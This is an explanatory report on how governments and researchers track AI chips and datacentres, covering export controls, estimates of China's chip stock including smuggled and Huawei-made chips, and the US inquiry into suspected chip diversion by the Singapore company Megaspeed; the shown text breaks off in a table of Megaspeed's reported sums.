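# Government Intelligence Collection on AI Chips and Datacentres

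## What agencies want to know about AI chips and datacentres

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells the most, including the H100 and its successor, the H200. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend series. Datacentres house thousands of these chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City.

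Governments track AI chips largely because chips are easier to track than anything else in AI. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, contrasts computing power, which is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain, with algorithms and know-how, which are much harder to contain. She also cautions that the computing power needed for a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so even a perfect count of a country's chips goes out of date as a measure of what the country can do with them.

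### From design file to datacentre

Nvidia's engineers lay out chips such as the H200 with electronic design automation software, which a handful of companies sell under licence. The licences are a record of who can design advanced chips, and suppliers can be prosecuted for selling to the wrong customer. In July 2025 one supplier, Cadence, pleaded guilty over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

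Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry's order book lists the customer, the design and the number of silicon wafers months before any chip exists. The customer may not be the chips' eventual owner. For example, the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design of Google's TPUs and orders them from TSMC, according to the methodology for Epoch AI's sales estimates.

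The processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes, so an agency can use the memory makers' shipments to estimate the maximum number of finished chips, whatever the designer discloses. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory on a common base and tests the result. The plant creates test records and gives each unit a serial number, and its production capacity also limits the number of finished chips.

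Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro install the chips in servers, commonly eight to a server. Customs forms then describe a server with a weight and a declared value, so an analyst has to infer that there are chips inside, and how many. Each resale adds invoices, bank transfers, export filings and company registrations, but the chips also become harder to trace because a distributor may know only the next buyer.

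The last trace is physical. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that an AI datacentre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Ten thousand H200s, rated at 700 watts each, would therefore need about 14 megawatts. The site would also need a grid connection and cooling equipment, and it would give off waste heat. Satellites can photograph some of this, but not the chips themselves.

When a chip seller is a listed company, public records alone can show roughly how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue by an estimated average price per chip. For sales up to October 2025, excluding versions made for China, this method gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given round figures of 4 million and 3 million, so the estimate was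 about 8 per cent above his figure for Hopper and 15 per cent below his figure for Blackwell. Epoch AI has no comparable accounts for Huawei and relies on outside analysts' estimates. Revenue figures also don't show where chips went after they were sold.

### Two units for counting

AI chips differ so much in performance that a simple count is misleading, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second ("dense" means without a shortcut that skips zeros) by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

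US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance or TPP: a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and for the H20, a weaker chip that it made for China, give:

- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP
- One H20 in H100-equivalents: 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15

A hundred thousand H20s thus come to about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it has the same TPP and counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though its larger memory makes it better at running big models. The unit is based on arithmetic alone, so it undervalues the H20 even more for running models. Nvidia optimised the H20 for that work and gave it fast memory.

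The two measures can also differ because of bit length. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Blackwell chips are far more powerful than Hopper chips in 4-bit operations, which Epoch AI's 8-bit standard leaves out. Export officials score a chip at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. The choice of bit length makes no difference for Hopper chips but can for Blackwell chips, so anyone comparing a government figure with a private one has to check which measure each one uses.

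### What the export controls restrict

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring licences to sell China chips above a performance threshold and computers containing them, citing their use in weapons design, military AI and surveillance. The threshold covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which had a slower link between chips, cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap with simpler thresholds based on total processing performance (TPP) and on TPP relative to the chip's area, and extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries. Chinese buyers could still get high-bandwidth memory largely without restriction until December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding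 the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme that limited computing power for most countries, which the Trump administration rescinded. BIS required a licence for Nvidia's H20 in 2025, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

President Trump then announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000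 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip.

The export conditions matter as much as the permission itself to anyone trying to count chips. The exporter must tell BIS how many units of the model it has shipped to US customers, and keep its total shipments to China and Macau to at most half that number. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The applicant must also list any remote users who are in, or whose parent companies are in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. BIS reserves the right to check the exporter's claims "using any methods it deems appropriate". Applicants for AI chip licences must also state the combined TPP of each item, according to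 the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, which republishes customs rules.

All this covers only declared trade, because smugglers file no paperwork. Even the declared trade was slow to start. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

### Who collects what

The US intelligence community has 18 members, which divide the work partly by collection method. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. It might obtain a reseller's messages to a buyer, subject to laws that protect Americans and US companies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses images, including infrared and radar, from commercial satellites and from satellites that the National Reconnaissance Office builds and runs.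 The CIA leads on human sources, and the Defense Intelligence Agency recruits its own for military purposes. A human source such as a foundry engineer can reveal what share of a factory's chips work, which photographs can't show.

The Defense Intelligence Agency also coordinates the measurement of physical signatures, such as vibration, chemical traces and stray electromagnetic emissions. A large electrical load has signatures of this kind, but there is no public information on how much anyone can learn from them about a working datacentre. Financial intelligence comes mainly through the Treasury, which has its own intelligence office and a separate bureau, FinCEN, that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Every agency uses open sources, and Epoch AI's estimates amount to open-source intelligence. The FBI investigates foreign spying inside the United States and works with BIS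 agents on export crimes.

BIS is outside the intelligence community, although it holds the licence applications and visits buyers to check end use. In *Meeting the China Challenge*, written for the research organisation MITRE, Stromecki (2023) argued that the intelligence agencies were poorly placed to cover this kind of subject because they had organised themselves around military threats. She thought they needed more expertise in supply chains and emerging technology, some of which the Commerce Department could supply. She also suggested that they use the methods they had developed against terrorist financing to uncover hidden Chinese ownership. Those methods seem well suited to investigating chip resale.

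Analysts have to interpret what the agencies collect. CSIS's *The Collection Edge* noted in 2020 that "data is not intelligence" and warned that the agencies already gathered far more than their analysts could process. If the NSA intercepts an invoice for 500 servers, for example, an analyst has to decide whether the invoice is genuine, whether each server holds eight chips, whether the shipment arrived, and whether the same servers appear on another dealer's books. The analyst then produces a judgement with a stated level of confidence, perhaps that a company "probably" holds about 4,000 chips.

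A judgement of that kind may be enough for a policymaker. It may also help BIS to put a company on its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, which requires reasonable cause based on specific facts. But it is not enough for a conviction, because a prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt with material that the defence can challenge. An agency may prefer to lose the case rather than expose an informant or an intercept. Investigators therefore often use intelligence as a tip and rebuild the case from invoices, emails and witnesses. This takes time, and Cadence's plea came four years after the last of the sales.

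### Five questions

An agency that follows AI chips wants to know how many there are, where they are, who controls them, what they are used for and what is coming next. The answers inform different decisions, and an answer that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another.

The number of chips matters most for warning. A country's total stock limits how large a model its developers can train and how many users they can serve, so officials who want to know whether a rival is catching up start with this number. They can work with a rough estimate, such as most of Epoch AI's, in which the top of the range is about twice the bottom. That range is too wide for BIS to enforce the 50 per cent limit on H200 shipments, so it requires exporters to supply the numbers.

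Enforcement officials need an address to check a shipment, and even that may not be enough, as BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. An arms-control style agreement on AI would also depend on knowing where chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret datacentres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers can increasingly spread one training run over several of them, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. In their simplest scheme, inspectors count the chips in a declared datacentre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This requires the other government's consent, and an agency working without it may still have to look for the buildings.

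Control is harder to establish than location, because one chip can have an owner, an operator and a tenant in three different countries. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI estimates what those developers run in a separate dataset, *AI Chip Users*. Enforcement depends on the distinction between owners and users. US rules apply according to where a buyer is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is, which company registers may not show. A Chinese developer can also rent a chip over a network without possessing it, and would then be missing from even a complete map of chips and their owners.

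How the chips are being used is probably the hardest thing to learn from outside. BIS justified its controls by how chips could be used, above all by militaries, but its thresholds are based on performance, which a laboratory can test before export. The same server can train a chatbot or simulate a weapon. Officials need to know which it is doing to enforce the bans on military end use, and the parties to an agreement that capped the size of training runs would also need to know how chips were being used. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power consumption could reliably show this if a state were trying to cheat. They see more promise in limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, which would again require access to the building. The group could then answer users' queries but could not usefully join a larger training run.

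Agencies also want advance warning of developments such as a factory under construction, a new Ascend design or a stockpile. BIS has to set its thresholds before it sees what companies will build to fit beneath them, and the A800 and H800 show how quickly a designer can respond. Advance warning depends heavily on human sources and intercepted communications, since a plan leaves few physical traces until someone starts construction or orders wafers. Chinese buyers likewise want to know what BIS will do next. BIS justified introducing the 2022 controls quickly by saying that six months' notice would have given these buyers time to stockpile. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), from Congress's auditor, reports that BIS issued its chip rules in a form it could enforce before the public comment period ended, partly for the same reason.

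## Counting the AI chips in China

There is no official count of the AI chips in China, so researchers outside government treat it as an accounting problem:

chips in China = legal imports + diverted imports + domestic production − losses

Diverted imports are chips that sellers moved into China in violation of US export rules. Losses are chips that have burnt out or gone out of use. Evidence for legal imports comes from company accounts, evidence for diverted imports from court cases and black-market listings, and evidence for domestic chips from factory capacity and memory supplies. The count leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

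ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, worked through the whole sum in spring 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these medians and 90 per cent ranges, in H100-equivalents, for roughly the end of 2025:

| Term | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Diverted imports | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
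| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Losses | no estimate | no estimate |

The medians add up to about 1.8 million. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from diverted chips, whose range is more than six times as wide as the range for legal imports.

### Legal imports

Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China are fairly easy to estimate. Both are listed American companies that report their revenue, and from late 2022 they sold versions of their chips designed for China that hardly anyone else bought. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion of H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. At about $12,000 each, that is roughly 1.5 million chips, or 220,000 H100-equivalents. The H800 adds about 116,000 H100-equivalents, the A800 38,000 and AMD's chips 22,000.

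A100s in China are harder to count, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide until the first controls in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that Chinese customers bought between 10 and 20 per cent of the total. ChinaTalk's figure of 197,789 A100s is therefore much less exact than it looks, since the main input to the model that produced it could be off by a third in either direction.

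The total number of AI chips China has bought legally has hardly grown since H20 sales stopped, but H200 sales could increase it quickly. Half a million H200s would more than double China's legal purchases up to the end of 2025.

### A ledger of owners

Epoch AI also keeps a ledger of who owns the world's AI chips, with China as a single entry. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used it to ask how many chips someone could hide from an international agreement on AI. They wrote that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million had smaller or unknown owners.

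These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million in the same unit. Counting physical chips instead gives a very different number for China, because most of its chips are weaker than an H100. ChinaTalk's list of Chinese-held Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips comes to about 3.2 million physical chips, equivalent to 1.16 million H100s. The H100-equivalent number is very close to the ledger's 1.12 million, while the physical count is nearly three times as large.

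"Traced" is also a strong word for what Epoch AI did, because it did not follow any chips. It started from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers brought in about half of its datacentre revenue, then divided that half between them using analysts' estimates. It attributed 21 per cent of Nvidia's datacentre revenue to Microsoft and 11 per cent to Meta, then raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent for 2025 because Meta's capital spending had grown so fast. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it used the capacity of two datacentres in Memphis. For CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, it used the chip counts and electrical capacity in company filings. The whole 15.7 million is made up of the holdings of the five largest American owners, who together have 71 per cent of the world total, plus about 550,000 H100-equivalents at xAI and 850,000 at CoreWeave.

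The remaining 3.36 million are untraced, but most probably belong to ordinary owners who had no reason to tell Epoch AI about them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Projects sponsored by foreign governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", brought in 15 per cent of the company's datacentre revenue that year, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

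The 3.36 million attributed to smaller and unknown owners includes smuggled chips. Nvidia recorded each of these as a sale, and Epoch AI assumes that none came from the largest customers, because the known cases went through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. But analysts cannot work out the number of smuggled chips by subtracting known holdings from the world total. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of that total. If the total were 5 per cent too high, correcting it would remove about a million, more than the entire smuggling estimate, and reduce the figure for smaller and unknown owners to 2.35 million.

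Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 15 April Epoch AI found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated that category, and the world total, by around 1 million H100-equivalents. Correcting it would have lowered any smuggling estimate based on the number of unexplained chips by the same amount.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ledger more cautiously. They expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is weak for China because not all of the chips there have named owners.

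Epoch AI assigns the 1.12 million to Chinese customers without naming the companies or buildings, so a secret site in China could be full of chips already included in that total.

The ledger also stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole earlier stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a 24 November 2026 update to the underlying sales data. In October, Epoch AI introduced a newer dataset that uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the computing power since 2022 went to China, including chips made there, whereas the ledger of owners has Chinese customers at just over 5 per cent. The two measure different things over different periods. Smuggling may explain part of the gap, since a server can appear in Chinese import records even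 if the exporter hid its destination. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the ledger's 1.12 million would bring China's share to almost 9 per cent.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

Later estimates build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged around 1,200 chips and those for separate cards around 400. This implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same server.

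Stock on one day doesn't give a year's sales, so CNAS also multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI lists CNAS's inputs as 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies them to see which totals come up most often. The median for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from about 20,000 to 800,000.

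For 2024, ChinaTalk used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each chip as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI counts the same chips as about 103,000 H100-equivalents, because roughly a third were older A100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, which gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. It raised that by 30 per cent, to 312,000, after prosecutors indicted people at the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting about $2.5 billion of servers.

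Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It calculates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from the chips leaving lawful supply chains and from those reaching buyers in China, because every smuggled chip has to do both.

Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing, accounts for about 111,000. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, so Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for that case. Its range for Megaspeed goes down to zero.

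Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 per cent. It argued that chip smuggling is more likely to be detected than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 actually arrived. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 80 per cent, the top of Epoch AI's range, would imply a total of about 160,000, and a rate of 10 per cent, the bottom, would imply 1.3 million. No public evidence shows which rate is closer to the truth, and tax evasion seems only loosely comparable to server smuggling.

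For the other end, Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method, using a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers for 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* had counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. The *Financial Times* then reported sales of over $1 billion in the three months after the H20 ban. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through these sellers and scaled up to include the rest. This gave a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

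The published figure of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is a weighted average of random draws from the two models. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the range. The resulting range may be too narrow. Averaging makes sense if the two models' errors tend to cancel out, but if one model is right and the other wrong, the range should be closer to the full spread of both. The models may also share some evidence, since the servers that the *Financial Times* saw on sale could include some of those in the Supermicro indictment.

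| Estimate | Published | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Later work has tested parts of these estimates without replacing the totals. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, the importing country may list where goods were made, while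 the exporting country lists the next port.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only what appeared in documents. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, the shipments would contain around 440 chips, roughly a thousandth of the 466,000 physical chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The comparison gives some idea of how little of the trade an agency would see if it relied on documents alone.

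### What China makes itself

Huawei supplies most of China's home-made AI chips. A foundry prints many copies of a processor, called dies, on a wafer of silicon, and the calculation starts there:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer holds about 80 such dies. Defects land more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. For illustration, at 0.2 defects per square centimetre about 26 per cent of the dies would work, enough for about 10 chips per wafer, while at 0.1 defects about 51 per cent would work, enough for about 20. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC, China's leading foundry, had processed could therefore still be wrong about the number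 of chips by a factor of two.

Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks Huawei cut the dies of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres because it expected to depend more on SMIC. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of these dies would yield about 32 working two-die chips.

Memory sets a separate limit on the number of finished chips, so the analyst calculates both limits and takes the lower one. Timing complicates the estimate because Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns parts to the quarter in which a manufacturer used them, which may be well before the chip was sold. Huawei also stockpiled foreign parts and used them over several years, so it may have acquired a part long before using it.

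High-bandwidth memory is currently the tighter limit, and Epoch AI builds its forecast for 2026 from each source of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, from a stockpile of Samsung memory and from memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 more 950DTs, with smuggled memory

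The forecast total is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, which gives the total some support, though actual output may differ. The parts of the forecast are less certain than the total. For example, the figure of 240,000 for the 950DT is based on a version with 96 gigabytes of memory. With the 144 gigabytes in Huawei's published specification, the same memory supply would be enough for only 160,000.

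US officials said that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expected it to be able to make "millions". Epoch AI's later estimate is 800,000, which is four times the officials' ceiling but well below SemiAnalysis's forecast.

Revenue offers a rough check on all three estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's AI chip revenue for 2025 at $7.5 billion. That works out at about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, $37,500 for 200,000 and $3,750 for 2 million. The highest price is close to that of an Nvidia B300, which is many times more powerful, and the lowest seems too low. The check is imperfect because Huawei may keep some chips for its own cloud business, but it suggests a figure somewhere near Epoch AI's.

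The officials may have meant only what Chinese factories could produce without foreign parts. That would make 200,000 less surprising, because much of Huawei's output in 2025 was not fully Chinese. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. A teardown can't show what share of the production run had the same parts, but it does show that "domestic production" partly depends on how many foreign parts Huawei bought before the rules tightened or smuggled in afterwards. The estimates of smuggled chips cover only finished chips and servers, so they leave out these parts.

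Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the old stockpile during 2026. It estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, compared with just under 4 per cent in 2026. An agency trying to predict China's stock of chips would therefore learn more from tracking shipments of Korean memory than from counting SMIC's wafers again.

ChinaTalk counts nine Chinese AI chip makers besides Huawei, led by Alibaba's chip division with 470,000 chips. Together, the nine account for about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count of chips in China omits them because it covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. The omitted total is almost a third as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

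### Losses and the total

None of these estimates subtracts chips that have worn out, though some certainly have. ChinaTalk says it made no deduction for burnt-out chips, and Epoch AI adds up sales. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the company's 2022 chips were retired during the following year, although many of those were weaker models. Smuggled chips may be lost at a higher rate because Nvidia will not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. If a tenth of China's stock had failed, the loss would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the H20s combined.

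A reasonable central estimate for the end of 2025, before subtracting losses, is 2 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips gives this total, as does adding smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers to Epoch AI's ledger. ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI, so the agreement between the two totals is only limited support for the estimate. Adding up the low ends of the ranges gives 1.2 million, and the high ends 3.3 million.

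A reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article provides one Chinese figure to compare with this. It cites a speech on a Chinese government website, according to which the country's AI computing power reached 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, but the comment does not give the bit length of the operations. If they are 16-bit, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s. If they are 8-bit, it equals about 800,000, which is less than the legal and domestic chips alone.

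### What US officials say

American officials have said much less in public than researchers have about the number of AI chips in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart the growth of AI computing clusters. They warned that the Chinese figures covered only verified systems and were lower bounds, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

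Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, confirmed on *Fox News Sunday* on 22 November 2026 that smuggling had occurred. Asked whether he could rule out that sensitive technology had reached China, he replied that some chips had "ended up in places that they should not". He did not identify the chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*. He pointed to a pending case against three executives, which he had brought when he was US attorney in Manhattan.

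Clayton was more careful with CNN. Cybernews' *US intel chief says Americans should be "proud" China gained access* quotes him saying that China appeared to have had access "based on the facts alleged in the indictment". He did not specify models, quantities, recipients or routes. The description fits the Supermicro case, which already accounts for half of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. His remarks therefore add almost nothing to the count, because they repeat, with the authority of his office, an allegation that the researchers had already included. The intelligence agencies may have a much better classified number, as ChinaTalk hoped, but Clayton's answers relied only on a public court document.

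## The Megaspeed inquiry into suspected chip diversion

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in datacentres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents out their computing power. Its case is the second-largest in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether any of Megaspeed's chips went on to China.

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?* says 7Road Holdings took the name Megaspeed in March 2023 under Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, became the owner in November 2023, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. The transfer mattered because US chip rules depend partly on the buyer's ultimate parent. Nvidia told the *New York Times* in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders,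 according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese account of the newspaper's investigation. But Alice Huang kept running the company after the transfer, and some reports still called her its controlling shareholder in November 2026.

### From site visit to criminal inquiry

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement it issued with the Justice Department in 2026. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the statement and dates it to 16 November, while the trade publication MeriTalk dates it to 17 November. The departments probably released it on the evening of the 16th, since the Reuters report appeared just before 1 a.m. Washington time on the 17th.

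A BIS official visited a Megaspeed datacentre in Malaysia in September 2024. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a *New York Times* article published a year later, reports that some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and that US officials worried Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

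Boxed servers at a datacentre are ambiguous evidence of diversion. A new datacentre may receive its hardware months before it has the power and cooling to run it, but a smuggler who expected inspectors would also want the boxes on site during the inspection. To distinguish the two cases, an inspector would need to record serial numbers and return later to check whether the same machines were running.

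In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and the request may well have prompted that decision. That month, US agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The presence of Singaporean officers suggests they met at the company's Singapore offices. If so, the agents could question her and read documents, but they couldn't count the servers in Malaysia and Indonesia.

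The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, though it is unclear when. According to the joint statement, this happened after the June check, while people familiar with the case told reporters that Justice asked BIS to pause its own work in late 2025. Both accounts could be true if prosecutors worked alongside BIS for some months before asking it to pause.

Investigators were looking for two possible offences. The first was physical diversion, in which Megaspeed or someone else moved chips from Southeast Asia to China. The second was a sale to a hidden Chinese buyer, which could break the rules even if the chips never left Malaysia. Renting computing power to Chinese customers over a network was not in itself illegal at the time, and BIS moved to restrict it only in November 2026. Megaspeed could therefore have had large Chinese customers without breaking the law.

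### Shipments after the no-sell list

The *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. The chips are thought to have included H200s and the newer Blackwell generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed.

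This reply is hard to reconcile with the no-sell list. Nvidia may have changed its mind after Commerce raised no objection, the list may have covered only the parent company, or the servers may have come from other firms. Trade records obtained by the *New York Times* in 2025 showed that most of Megaspeed's chips had come through the American arm of a Chinese company penalised for supplying technology to the military. Even if Nvidia refuses to sell to Megaspeed directly, a server maker that already holds Nvidia chips can fill the order unless Nvidia tells it not to and checks that it complies.

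If Commerce did give permission, one part of the department was clearing shipments to a company that another part was investigating. Neither account is detailed enough to establish who gave the permission or in what form. Until the November 2026 rule, an ordinary shipment of these chips to Malaysia needed no licence unless the buyer was Chinese-owned or otherwise restricted, so BIS may have had no licence application from Speedmatrix naming the final users.

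### What the money shows

Reporters have published several large sums for Megaspeed's business, and they measure different things:

| Amount | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Nvidia products that Megaspeed acquired, from the *New York Times* | To October 2025 |
| About $4.6 billion | Speedmatrix's imports from one server supplier, from the *Financial Times* | One year |
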